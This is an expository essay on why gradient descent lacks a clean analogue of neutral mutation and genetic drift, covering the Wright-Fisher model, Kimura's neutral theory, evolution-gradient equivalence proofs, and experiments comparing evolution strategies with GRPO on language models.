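# Why gradient descent lacks a clean analogue of neutral mutation and genetic drift

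## Neutral mutation, genetic drift and gradient descent: the basic ideas

Population genetics is the study of how the genetic make-up of a population changes from one generation to the next. Some of that change comes from natural selection, in which variants spread because they help their carriers survive and reproduce. A neutral mutation is a heritable change that does not alter its carrier's expected number of offspring. It can still spread through a whole population, or vanish from it, because reproduction in a finite population depends partly on chance. Biologists call this effect of chance genetic drift. They can calculate how often drift should spread a neutral mutation through the whole population, and they use the result as a baseline for detecting selection.

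Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, resembles evolution in that it changes a complicated system through a long series of small steps. A network, like a genome, also has many possible changes that make no difference to how well it performs. A counterpart of neutral mutation in training, if one exists, would provide a baseline, which is a calculated expectation of what a network would look like if training had not favoured the feature under study.

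### The Wright-Fisher model

The standard model of genetic drift is the Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, two founders of the mathematical theory. It greatly simplifies real populations by assuming that the number of individuals, N, never changes, generations do not overlap, and no variant gives any advantage. Humans and most other animals are diploid, carrying two copies of each gene, so the population holds 2N copies. The model forms the next generation by drawing 2N copies at random from the present one, putting each copy back after drawing it. This only approximates diploid reproduction, since it lets an offspring take both its copies from the same parent, but Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, accept the approximation because it makes the mathematics easy.

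Suppose a variant has frequency p, so that a fraction p of the 2N copies are of that kind. The number of copies in the next generation then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. On average the frequency stays at p, with no tendency up or down. The variance of the change in one generation is

p(1 − p) / 2N.

If N = 500 and p = 0.5, the variance is 0.25/1000, or 0.00025, and the standard deviation is about 0.016. A variant in half of the copies this generation will typically be in between 48.4 and 51.6 per cent of them in the next. These small changes accumulate, because each generation starts from the frequency where the last one ended and nothing pulls it back towards 0.5. After a hundred generations the standard deviation is about 0.15. With N = 50,000, the typical change in a single generation is ten times smaller.

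The walk stops when the variant's frequency reaches 0, where the variant is lost, or 1, where every member of the population carries it, which biologists call fixation. In simulations that started from p = 0.5, Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues found that every run with N = 10 ended in loss or fixation, while the largest populations had reached neither by the end of the run. Drift therefore removes variation, but slowly. The probability that two randomly drawn copies differ falls by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation, so in a population of a million people with a generation time of 20 years, it halves in about 28 million years.

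Real populations break the model's assumptions because their sizes fluctuate and some individuals have far more offspring than others. Geneticists therefore replace N in the variance with an effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift as the real one. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) gives the variance as p(1 − p)/2Ne.

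### Kimura's substitution rate

Eventually, all the copies of a gene in a population will descend from a single copy alive today. If no copy has an advantage, each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a neutral variant's chance of fixation equals its current frequency. A new mutation starts as one copy, so its chance is 1/2N, or one in a thousand in the population of 500. Most new mutations disappear early. More than a third leave no copies in the next generation, and Fisher put the chance of lasting a hundred generations at 2 per cent. Those that reach fixation take about 4Ne generations on average, or some 2,000 in this population.

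Now let u be the rate at which neutral mutations arise, per gene copy per generation. The population has 2N copies, so 2Nu new neutral mutations appear in it each generation, and each has a chance 1/2N of reaching fixation. The rate of completed replacements, or substitutions, is

2Nu × 1/2N = u.

Population size cancels out of the neutral substitution rate. With u at one in a million, a population of 500 produces one new neutral mutation in a thousand generations, and one in a thousand of those reaches fixation. A population of 500,000 produces one every generation, and one in a million reaches fixation. Both average one substitution per million generations. Effective population size does not affect this rate either, because it determines how fast frequencies drift, not which copy reaches fixation. By contrast, a mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has about a 2 per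 cent chance of establishing itself in any large population, more or less regardless of its size, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which such mutations take over.

The result comes from the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura. *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, his 1968 paper, started from comparisons of proteins such as haemoglobin between mammals. Extrapolated to the whole genome, the differences implied about one nucleotide substitution every two years, whereas J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection could produce roughly one every 300 generations. Kimura concluded that many of the mutations must be neutral. He later remarked that the formula was only implicit in that paper, and stressed that the rate is a long-term average, meaningful only over periods much longer than a single substitution takes.

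The equation also predicts that a given protein should change at a steady rate in different lineages, and Kimura found evidence for this among vertebrates. The evidence was weaker support for the neutral theory than it first seemed, because defenders of selection adjusted their assumptions until their models also predicted a steady rate.

### Nearly neutral mutations

An effect too small to detect need not be zero, so it matters how small is small enough. Let s be the difference in fitness (expected number of offspring, relative to others) between an individual with two copies of the mutation and one with none, and suppose that one copy has half the effect. A formula in *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* covers the whole range from harmful to helpful. It is for organisms with a single copy of each gene, but it carries over to diploids with s defined in this way, and for small effects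 it comes down to

substitution rate / mutation rate = x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = 2Ns.

As x approaches 0, the ratio approaches 1, which is Kimura's result. In the population of 500, a harmful mutation with s = −0.0001 has x = −0.1 and becomes fixed at 95 per cent of the neutral rate. The rate falls to 58 per cent of neutral with s = −0.001, and to about one twentieth of 1 per cent with s = −0.01. So selection makes little difference when the magnitude of s is well below 1/2N, but its effect grows quickly above that. Whether a mutation is effectively neutral therefore depends on the population size as well as on s. The mutation with s = −0.001 becomes fixed at more than half the neutral rate in a population of 500, but has practically no chance of becoming fixed in one of 50,000.

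*Inferring demographic and selective histories from population genomic data* (Soni and Jensen, 2025) uses this cut-off, classing harmful mutations with 2Ns below 1 as "effectively neutral". Other biologists have put the line at Ns = 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The philosophers Hayley Clatterbuck and Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin object to saying that drift "dominates" selection below such a line, because N and s together produce one spread of possible outcomes. Their objection to the wording is fair, but it does not affect the calculation of how often mutations of a given effect become fixed.

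### What counts as genetic drift

Philosophers of biology disagree about what genetic drift is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces one answer, that drift is indiscriminate sampling, through John Beatty, Jonathan Hodge and Roberta Millstein. An example is a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn, since a ball's colour has no influence on whether it is drawn. Similarly, on this view, reproduction counts as drift when the heritable physical differences between individuals are causally irrelevant to who leaves more offspring. When those differences are relevant, the process is selection.

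Robert Brandon rejects this, objecting that biologists do not divide the cases that way and that hardly any real case is perfectly indiscriminate. He sees a single process, sampling. Selection is the part of the result that matches expected differences in reproductive success, and drift is "any deviation from the expected levels of reproduction due to sampling error".

Suppose birds find red beetles more easily than black ones, but in one unlucky year they eat more black ones. Millstein counts this as selection with an improbable outcome, because colour did affect the beetles' chances of being eaten. Brandon counts the departure from the expected outcome as drift. In *Two kinds of drift?*, Jeler argues that both can be right, because drift can arise in two ways. If cows tread on snails for reasons unrelated to shell colour, drift has its own cause, separate from selection. In the beetle case,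 the only cause at work is the one selection depends on, and drift arises because that cause is probabilistic.

Results alone cannot show whether drift or selection took place. Millstein (2006), in *Discussion of “Four Case Studies on Chance in Evolution”*, describes a variant whose frequency rises and falls over the generations, and points out that either chance sampling in a small population or selection in a changing environment could produce that curve. Millstein also treats drift as independent of whether the world is deterministic. Even if every death had a sufficient cause, the process would still be drift, provided that the variant was not among the causes. A computer's use of a fixed rule to draw "random" numbers therefore does not rule out something like drift.

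Beatty's and Millstein's definition of drift as indiscriminate sampling is more useful than Brandon's for comparing drift with another process. Brandon defines drift as a departure from the expected result, which occurs in almost any noisy procedure, so his definition would apply nearly everywhere outside biology. To apply Beatty's and Millstein's, we have to ask what the procedure samples and whether the differences between the sampled things affect which are chosen.

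### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and w denotes the full list of them. Training uses a measure of how badly the network performs, called the loss. Comparing the network's output on training example i with the desired output gives an error ℓᵢ(w), and the loss L(w) is the average of these errors over all the training examples.

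The gradient, written ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed where they were. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

new w = w − η∇L(w).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The computer then calculates the gradient at the new position and steps again, often many thousands of times.

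Using all the data for every step takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses the gradient of the loss on only a minibatch, a small random batch of examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. For example, a model with one parameter w might have an error of (w − 1)² on one training example and (w − 3)² on a second. The average error is lowest at w = 2, where the two slopes are +2 and −2 and cancel. Gradient descent on all the data stays at that point if it starts there, but SGD with batches of one example and η = 0.1 steps to 1.8 if it draws the first example and to 2.2 if it draws the second.

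Minibatch noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the data. When batches are random, this noise averages to zero, and its covariance matrix Σ gives its strength in each direction. The Wright-Fisher model also uses a random sample in place of the whole, and this similarity is the main reason to suspect that training has its own form of genetic drift.

### Three meanings of "drift"

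The word causes trouble here, because three fields use it for different things. In genetics it has meant chance change in frequencies since Wright adopted it around 1930. (Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, credits Wright's long paper of 1931; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the word in Wright's work of 1929.)

Mathematicians use it for nearly the opposite. A stochastic differential equation describes a quantity that moves partly predictably and partly at random, in the form

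dx = a dt + b dW,

where dW is a small random kick with an average of zero. The name for a, the predictable part, is the "drift" term, and the random part is the diffusion term. Population geneticists work with equations of this family. Johri and colleagues give one in which M is the average change in frequency per generation, from selection for instance, and V is the variance that comes from sampling. Genetic drift is in V. In the mathematicians' vocabulary the drift term is M, so that selection is "drift" and genetic drift is not. Papers on SGD generally follow the mathematicians. "Systematic motion" is a safer name for movement with a predictable direction, and "random wandering" for movement with none, whose mean squared distance grows in proportion to time.

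Fisher himself got this distinction wrong. In 1922 he transformed frequency to a scale on which the sampling variance would be the same everywhere. Chance sampling does not change the frequency on average, and Fisher wrongly assumed that this was also true on the new scale. Because the transformation is nonlinear, random changes that average to zero in frequency produce a small average change on the new scale. According to Charlesworth, Fisher sent a copy of the paper to Wright, who used the same model but a different method and found that drift removes variation at a rate of 1/2N per generation, twice Fisher's figure. Their correspondence about the discrepancy led Fisher to the term he had left out. Noise can therefore produce systematic motion, and whether it appears to do so can depend on the coordinates used.

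Neuroscientists use "drift" in a third sense. In "representational drift", the set of brain cells that responds to a familiar place or stimulus gradually changes while the animal's behaviour stays much the same. The term describes this observation without specifying its cause, which might be random wandering or systematic motion.

### What makes neutral evolution a usable baseline

Kimura's calculation depends on two features of neutral evolution, one for each factor in the product 2Nu × 1/2N. A third feature follows from these two.

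The factor 2Nu requires that neutral mutations arise at some rate u that does not depend on what they would do for their carriers. Organisms do not produce a mutation because it would be useful, or hold it back because it would be useless. The mutation rate still varies with the position in the genome, the type of change and the state of the organism, and stress can alter it.

The fixation probability of 1/2N assumes random sampling among variants. Several variants must coexist in the population, since otherwise no frequency can drift, and every copy must be equally likely to be passed on.

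The third feature is that biologists can calculate the resulting rate from quantities they can estimate without first knowing what selection did. One test for selection, dN/dS, compares the substitution rate at sites where a mutation changes a protein with the rate at sites where it does not. Over shorter periods, biologists can test for selection by comparing observed changes with the Wright-Fisher variance. *Life-history trade-offs explain local adaptation in Arabidopsis thaliana* reports a field experiment that began with 200 strains of a small weed in equal numbers and sampled the survivors after two winters. The researchers first calculated that chance alone would produce an average change of zero in each variant's frequency p, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p). *A Population Genomic Assessment of Three Decades of Evolution* describes simulations of 465 generations of pure drift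 in a fruit fly population in Rhode Island. The researchers needed these simulations before they could draw conclusions from the changes they had observed.

The baseline can be calculated, but it is not easy to get right. Soni, Pfeifer and Jensen (2023), in *The effects of mutation and recombination rate heterogeneity*, call the neutral and nearly neutral theories the most commonly used null, but they want a fuller model than drift at constant population size. A population that has recently grown has an excess of rare variants, and so does one in which a helpful mutation has just swept through, so anyone who assumes a constant size may mistake growth for selection. In their work on human genomes, Soni and Jensen therefore first reconstructed the history of the populations from 146 stretches of DNA at least 10,000 letters away from the nearest functional region, then estimated the effects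 of selection on the genes.

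## Blind mutation and computed updates: what the equivalence proofs show

Kimura's calculation begins with a supply of 2Nu neutral mutations each generation. These mutations arise because a copying error changes a letter of DNA whether or not the change will make a difference. Selection can act only afterwards, when a carrier lives, breeds or dies with the change.

Gradient descent works in the opposite order, calculating how the loss would respond to each parameter before changing any of them. It does this by backpropagation, which runs the network on some examples, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find the slope of the loss for each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is (w₁ − 3)², so w₂ has no effect on the loss. At w₁ = 1 the slopes are −4 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient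 descent moves w₁ to 1.4 in the first step and never changes w₂. A mutation process would alter w₂ as often and by as much as w₁.

Gradient descent has no separate stage at which a neutral change could be proposed, so it has no neutral changes to filter out and no rate u at which they arise. The closest equivalent to such a stage is the random choice of starting values, which does not depend on the loss but happens only once.

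Several researchers have nevertheless proved that evolution and gradient descent are equivalent under certain conditions. If the equivalence were complete, the order of events would not matter, and neutral mutation would have a counterpart in training.

### The average step and the scatter around it

Let the genome be a list of numbers x, and let f(x) be its fitness. In these models "fitness" usually means a score that the process tends to increase, such as the loss with its sign reversed, and not an expected number of offspring. A parent x produces one mutant, x + m. The mutation m is random, with no preferred direction and a variance of s² in each coordinate. (Here s measures the size of mutations, not the strength of selection.) The mutant replaces the parent with probability

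1/2 + k × (its fitness advantage),

where k sets how strongly selection favours the fitter of the two. For a small mutation the advantage is g·m, where g is the gradient of f, and g·m means each coordinate's slope times its change, added up.

The genome moves by m if the mutant wins and stays put otherwise. The expected step is therefore

E[m(1/2 + k g·m)] = ½E[m] + kE[m(g·m)] = ks²g.

The first term is zero because the mutations average to zero. In the second, changes in different coordinates are uncorrelated, so only each coordinate's own variance remains. The genome therefore moves, on average, up the fitness gradient, as it would under gradient ascent with a learning rate of ks².

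The same calculation gives an expected squared step in a single coordinate of ½E[mᵢ²] = s²/2, because the term involving k averages to zero. The gradient does not appear in this result. A coordinate with no slope has an expected step of zero, but it still takes random steps with a variance of about s²/2 per generation, like every other coordinate.

Suppose s = 0.01 and k = 1, with a slope of 2 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. Over 10,000 generations, the first coordinate rises by 2 on average, give or take 0.7. The second changes by zero on average, also give or take 0.7. Gradient ascent with the matching learning rate of 0.0001 also raises the first coordinate by 2, but the second does not move. Averaging 10,000 independent evolutionary runs shrinks the second coordinate's displacement to about 0.007, which makes the two methods look alike. The averaging produces this match by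 removing the neutral evolution, and it would remove genetic drift from the Wright-Fisher model in the same way.

One could complain that a parent and a single mutant are hardly a population. The argument does extend to larger ones, if mutations are so rare that each reaches fixation or disappears before the next arises. The probability of replacement is then the fixation probability. For effects well below 1/2N, the formula for nearly neutral mutations in the previous section reduces to about

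1/2N + Δ/2,

where Δ is the fitness difference between carrying two copies and none. This has the same form as before, a constant plus a multiple of the advantage. If 2Nu mutations arise per generation, the expected movement is 2Nu × s²g/2, or Nus²g. The variance along a flat direction is 2Nu × s²/2N, or us². Population size multiplies the first and cancels out of the second, just as it cancelled out of Kimura's substitution rate. While effects stay below the threshold, a population ten times larger climbs ten times as fast and looks more like gradient ascent, yet it accumulates neutral change at the old rate.

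### Mutation and selection on real networks

Physicists had the essential result in the 1990s for simulated particles moving in a force field. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues extended it to neural networks in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). They mutated all of a network's parameters at once and used the Metropolis rule, a standard tool in physics, to decide whether to keep the result. The rule accepts every mutation that does not raise the loss, and accepts one that raises it by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), so a larger β makes the rule stricter.

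For small mutations, the average movement under this rule is gradient descent with learning rate βs²/2, and the noise variance is s² in every direction. That is double the figure derived above, because the Metropolis rule accepts almost every small mutation rather than half of them. When β is infinite, the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average step is then about 0.4s downhill regardless of how steep the slope is, and the noise variance is s²/2.

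The simulations matched the theory on average. In one, a network with 90 parameters learned a sine curve under the strictest rule, and the mean of 1,000 runs stayed close to gradient descent, except for some discrepancy in the largest weights. The match also held for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. With a looser rule (β = 1,000) and a wider network, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still approximated it.

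The formulas suggest that strictness matters so much because it determines whether neutral variance depends on the mutation size s. Under the looser rule, the variance that builds up along a flat direction while the network descends a given distance does not depend on s, because smaller mutations need more generations to cover that distance. Under the strictest rule, this variance is proportional to s, so shrinking the mutations makes single runs converge on gradient descent by making neutral change negligible next to selected change.

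The equivalence holds only while there is a slope to descend. On a plateau, mutations don't change the loss, so the rule accepts them all and the network's parameters change randomly, with variance s² per generation, where gradient descent would stand still. For finite β, Whitelam and colleagues also show that the probability of a parameter setting becomes proportional to e^(−βL) in the long run, so two settings with the same loss are equally probable. This is the kind of neutral expectation biologists use, and it follows from the blind proposals. Plain gradient descent has no comparable distribution, because its starting point determines where it ends up.

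Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extended the strictest case to a parent with M offspring, of which the best replaces the parent unless all of them are worse. Adding offspring speeds up the descent slowly, by a factor that grows with the square root of ln M. It also increases the random movement perpendicular to the gradient, where the noise variance is s²(1 − 2⁻ᴹ). This variance rises from s²/2 with one offspring to 97 per cent of s² with five. The term in brackets is the probability that at least one mutation lowers the loss. Each selected mutation also carries random changes in other directions, much as a neutral variant in an asexual organism can spread because it sits in the same genome as a helpful one.

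These sideways changes are not all harmless. Where the loss surface curves upwards they raise the loss, and this slows the algorithm down. Whitelam estimates that a single-offspring search is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature).

If a million directions all curve equally, the search is slower by a factor of several million. But in trained networks, most directions are nearly flat and a few curve sharply. With a distribution of curvatures at the steep end of what researchers have measured in networks, the factor for a million parameters is only about 24. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument and not a proof, because it assumes a fixed bowl-shaped surface, which real networks need not have. If it is roughly right, blind search can train large networks because most of its random movement is in neutral or nearly neutral directions,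 where it has little effect on the loss. Gradient descent moves little or not at all in these directions.

In Whitelam's test on a network with 241 parameters, mutation, on average, stopped matching gradient descent once the gradient became small compared with the mutation size times the largest curvature. This happens near a minimum, where neutral change would matter most, so the equivalence is least reliable there.

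### Noise of the wrong shape

So far the comparison has been with gradient descent on all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds noise, but this noise is very different from that of blind mutation, even though both processes can be called "gradient descent plus noise". Suppose that on every training example, the gradient for one weight is twice the gradient for another, and that both gradients average to zero over all the data. Every batch then gives gradients in the same 1 to 2 ratio, so SGD always moves the two weights together. A blind mutation is as likely to move them in opposite directions as in the same direction, and its chance of being accepted depends only on the average slope, which is zero, so the two weights wander independently.

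Defenders of the equivalence can rightly reply that a less simplified model of evolution would also have correlated noise, because mutations can be more likely in some directions than others and environments vary between generations, somewhat as batches do. But if mutations have a covariance matrix C, the derivation above gives an expected step of kCg and a noise covariance of C/2, so choosing C to imitate the minibatch noise Σ also changes the average step, which in general no longer points along the gradient. Varying the environment avoids this problem, but the correlated noise then comes from fluctuations in the direction of selection, and blind mutations still add their own noise.

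The agreement in the mean is also less impressive than it looks, because almost any procedure that tries small random changes and tends to keep the better ones will follow the gradient on average. Small mutations with no preferred direction cannot favour one direction over another, and any smooth fitness function is approximately linear over a short enough distance, so the expected step can only follow the gradient. A defender can fairly reply that nobody put the gradient into the model, and that it emerged from a preference for fitter variants. That is a good answer when explaining how selection increases fitness, where the exact noise may well be a detail. But the noise is central to the question of neutral evolution, because neutral evolution consists of it.

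*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) offers a proof that does include minibatches. Its algorithms try a number of random changes, test each on the same batch that SGD would use, and adopt the best. As the number of candidate changes goes to infinity, the chosen change converges in mean to the SGD step. The evolutionary algorithm has the same batch noise as SGD because it uses the same batches, and the extra scatter from trying only finitely many candidates disappears in the limit.

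The theorem's conditions exclude neutral evolution almost completely. The gradient must be non-zero, and the underlying biological model assumes strong selection and mutations rare enough to be tested one at a time. Kucharavy and colleagues do connect the missing scatter with genetic drift. They treat a finite number of candidates as a source of additional noise, and suggest that neutral drift might serve the same role as noise added artificially in large-batch training.

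That scatter is very large. They calculate that random sampling has no realistic chance of coming within 30 degrees of the gradient in more than about 100 dimensions. Their experiment used 20 candidates per step on a network with 9,854 parameters, which learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps. By Whitelam's formula, the best of 20 small mutations in a space of that size makes an angle of about 89 degrees with the gradient. Consistent with this, the angles between the changes that lowered the loss were statistically indistinguishable from those between random changes. An algorithm can evidently learn while nearly all of each step is perpendicular to the gradient, and in that respect its path is very different from the one it is equivalent to in the limit.

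### Adding the missing drift

A looser kind of unification avoids limits altogether. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes within lineages. Frank rewrites it as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

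The force f is typically the slope of performance, the matrix M rescales it, b covers momentum and similar effects, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. Natural selection, SGD and Newton's method all fit this form with different terms. Frank describes the law as a notational partition of change, and adds the noise term "to complete the FMB law" without deriving it from reproduction in a finite population. Two processes can therefore share the formula even if only one of them has noise along flat directions.

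Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects to this omission and criticizes the Metropolis rule as an import from physics from which biologists learn nothing about drift. Grimmer's alternative starts with an asexual population so large that chance averages out. Blind mutation adds a variance of μ² in every direction each generation. While the population's covariance matrix V remains small, the average genome moves by V times the gradient of log fitness, so V acts as a learning rate.

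Mutation keeps increasing V, and eventually the approximation fails. Grimmer's remedy is to follow only a narrower sub-population chosen at random, and this brings in noise, because the average of a part differs from the average of the whole. If people's heights have a variance of 100 cm² and one divides them into groups with a variance of 64 cm² each, the group averages have a variance of 36 cm². Picking a group at random therefore shifts the average by about 6 cm. In general, the random shift has the covariance

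W = μ²I − (V_next − V_now),

where I is the identity matrix, which here means the same amount in every direction. A constant learning rate leaves V unchanged, so that W = μ²I. A falling learning rate requires more noise than this, and a rising one requires less.

Grimmer presents SGD as already compatible with evolution, but the compatibility depends on adding this noise to every parameter at every step, including parameters that do nothing. Minibatches do not supply this noise. Grimmer models minibatch variation separately, as an environment that changes between generations. Read this way, the result identifies the added noise as what gradient descent lacks.

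In one of the paper's thought experiments, a population starts in a corner of a maze where fitness is the same everywhere on the floor and drops to zero at the walls. If one repeatedly chooses a sub-population at random and follows it, the lineage almost surely gets out eventually. If one always follows the most typical sub-population instead, the noise disappears and the lineage never moves. Gradient ascent would not move either. The undivided population gets out without drift, because blind mutation spreads it along the corridors. Blind mutation is therefore enough to explore flat ground without chance sampling, and gradient ascent has neither. The optimiser Adam can keep moving across a flat floor using momentum from earlier gradients, but Grimmer counts this as a departure from evolution and modifies the momentum so that it only amplifies a gradient that is still present.

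W is less clearly genetic drift in the ordinary sense. Drift in the Wright-Fisher model depends on population size, which does not appear in W. Grimmer's sub-populations are a bookkeeping device that the modeller can choose freely. If the modeller follows a single individual in each generation, all of a lineage's movement counts as drift, and selection appears only in how many descendants each lineage has. If the modeller instead follows the whole population, there is no drift.

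The formula also needs a mutation rate, which ordinary training does not have. In a test on a narrow curving ridge, a standard problem for optimisers, Grimmer set μ² to 0.0001, while the steepness of the ridge limited the learning rate to about 0.000003. Gradient ascent with the prescribed noise then behaved mostly as a random walk. A much smaller μ² would have kept it closer to ordinary gradient ascent, but gradient ascent does not determine which value is right.

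## Directions that receive no gradient

The noise that Grimmer adds reaches every parameter, including those that have no effect. Plain gradient descent leaves such parameters at their starting values, like w₂ in the previous section's example. Few parameters in real models have no effect at all, but a large model can have many combinations of parameters that make no difference to any training example, and these also stay at their starting values.

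### Linear regression with more weights than examples

Linear regression is the simplest model in which this happens on a large scale. It predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, so its prediction for example i is w·xᵢ, where xᵢ is the list of inputs. If the correct answer is yᵢ and the error is ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², the gradient for that example is

(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

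The part in brackets is a single number, the amount by which the prediction is too high. The gradient is therefore always a multiple of the input list, and every training step adds multiples of the input lists to the weights. With n examples, the weights after any number of steps are

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ,

where w₀ is the starting point and the c's depend on how training went. Now take a direction u at right angles to every input list, so that u·xᵢ = 0 for all i. Multiplying both sides by u removes every term except the first and leaves u·w = u·w₀, so the weights have not moved in that direction at all. A model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples has at least 900 independent directions of this kind.

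Suppose a linear model has two weights and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly, so the minima form a line. Gradient descent with a small learning rate ends at (1, 2) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (3, 1) if it starts at (2, −1), where the first prediction is the same. The two runs stay (2, −1) apart however long they last. Both weights change in both runs, so checking the weights one at a time would not reveal that the direction (2, −1) receives no gradient.

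Minibatches make no difference here. The gradient on a batch is an average of multiples of input lists, so minibatch noise has no component along u, and neither does momentum, which averages past gradients. Blind mutation would carry the weights along the line at random. (Weight decay and the optimiser Adam can also move them along u, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

### Units that are always off and tokens that never occur

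Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a ReLU in the first layer has one input that ranges from 0 to 4, a weight of 1 and a bias of −5. The total lies between −5 and −1, so the unit outputs zero for every example. A small change to the weight or the bias leaves the output at zero, so neither gets a gradient and the unit stays off for the rest of training. The weights that carry its output to the next layer get no gradient either, because they are multiplied by zero.

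Blind mutation could switch the unit back on. If each mutation changes every parameter by about 0.01, then after about 600 accepted mutations the unit's highest total will typically have moved by 1, which is enough to switch it on. These mutations are all neutral until the unit comes on. The freeze need not be permanent in deeper layers, because a unit's inputs there come from other units that are still learning, and changes in those can push its total above zero.

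Language models can also have unused parameters in their embedding table, which holds a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model looks up a token's row whenever the token appears in the text, so if a token never appears in the training text, its row is never used and keeps its random starting values. This holds only if the model uses the table for nothing else. Many models also use it to predict the next token, and then every row affects the loss at every step. Training lowers the probability of all the tokens that did not come next, including any token that never occurs, and so keeps changing that token's row.

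A gene that has lost its function accumulates mutations over generations at the full neutral rate u. A dead unit or an unread embedding row receives no gradient, so it keeps exactly the values it had at initialisation. Any test for selection therefore lacks a neutral rate to compare with.

### Evolution strategies on a flat landscape

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared a training method that wanders along irrelevant directions with one that, in theory, stays put. The wandering method is evolution strategies (ES), which needs no gradients. At each step, ES makes N copies of the model, adds small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then updates the model by

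new w = w + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Here εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i, before scaling, and α sets the size of the step. Zᵢ is the copy's standardised score: its score minus the average over all copies, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Changes that scored above average therefore count positively, and those below average negatively.

On a completely flat landscape, where no parameter affects the score, the copies' scores differ only through measurement noise. One might expect the model to stay roughly where it is. But standardising stretches even tiny differences to a fixed size, so that the squares of the N standardised scores always add up to N. Each parameter's step then has a variance of (α²/N²) × N, or α²/N. The steps are independent of each other, so over T steps and d parameters the expected squared distance from the starting point is

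squared distance = α²Td/N.

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this comes to 7,500, a distance of about 87.

The formula also covers the irrelevant directions of a real task. As in Whitelam's algorithms, random changes in those directions come along with the useful ones, because ES weights each copy as a whole. The irrelevant changes make up nearly all of the movement. Even without measurement noise in the scores, only about eight billionths of a step's squared length would lie along the gradient. ES can still learn because the movements along the gradient add up, while the rest largely cancel.

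### Two methods with similar accuracy

The other method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to each question (eight in this experiment). GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average and uses gradients to make the above-average answers more likely.

Hoy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with both methods. The four tasks were Countdown (reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers), mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each had 200 training questions. When they trained Qwen on one task at a time, its accuracy in per cent was:

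| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Running 100 steps of ES took about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO. Llama started much lower on Countdown, at about 2 per cent, but reached 37 to 38 per cent with either method.

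They then trained Qwen on the four tasks in turn, for 100 ES steps each, and measured how far its parameters had moved from the original model's. The predictions below come from the flat-landscape formula with the model's exact parameter count of 4.02 billion.

| After training on | Predicted distance | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
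| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The agreement is remarkable because Hoy and colleagues fitted nothing to the data. Four times as many steps took the model twice as far, as expected for a random walk, even though the task changed three times along the way.

A longer run of 500 steps on a single task gave the same result. Squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly, at a rate 3.6 per cent below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4 per cent above it for Llama. Every large weight matrix in both models came within 10 per cent of its own prediction, but small sets of parameters that rescale the signals between layers did not. In Llama, most of these moved quickly at first, then levelled off, as parameters do when the loss curves upwards on both sides and pulls them back.

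GRPO also concentrated its changes in fewer parameters than ES did. After GRPO, about 88 per cent of Qwen's parameters were within 0.00001 of their original values, compared with 2 to 4 per cent after ES. The two overall changes were nearly perpendicular. Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no loss barrier between the two trained models. When they mixed the models' parameters in three different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' accuracies. Three mixtures could miss a narrow barrier, but the result is consistent with the two methods reaching different places on a broad plateau.

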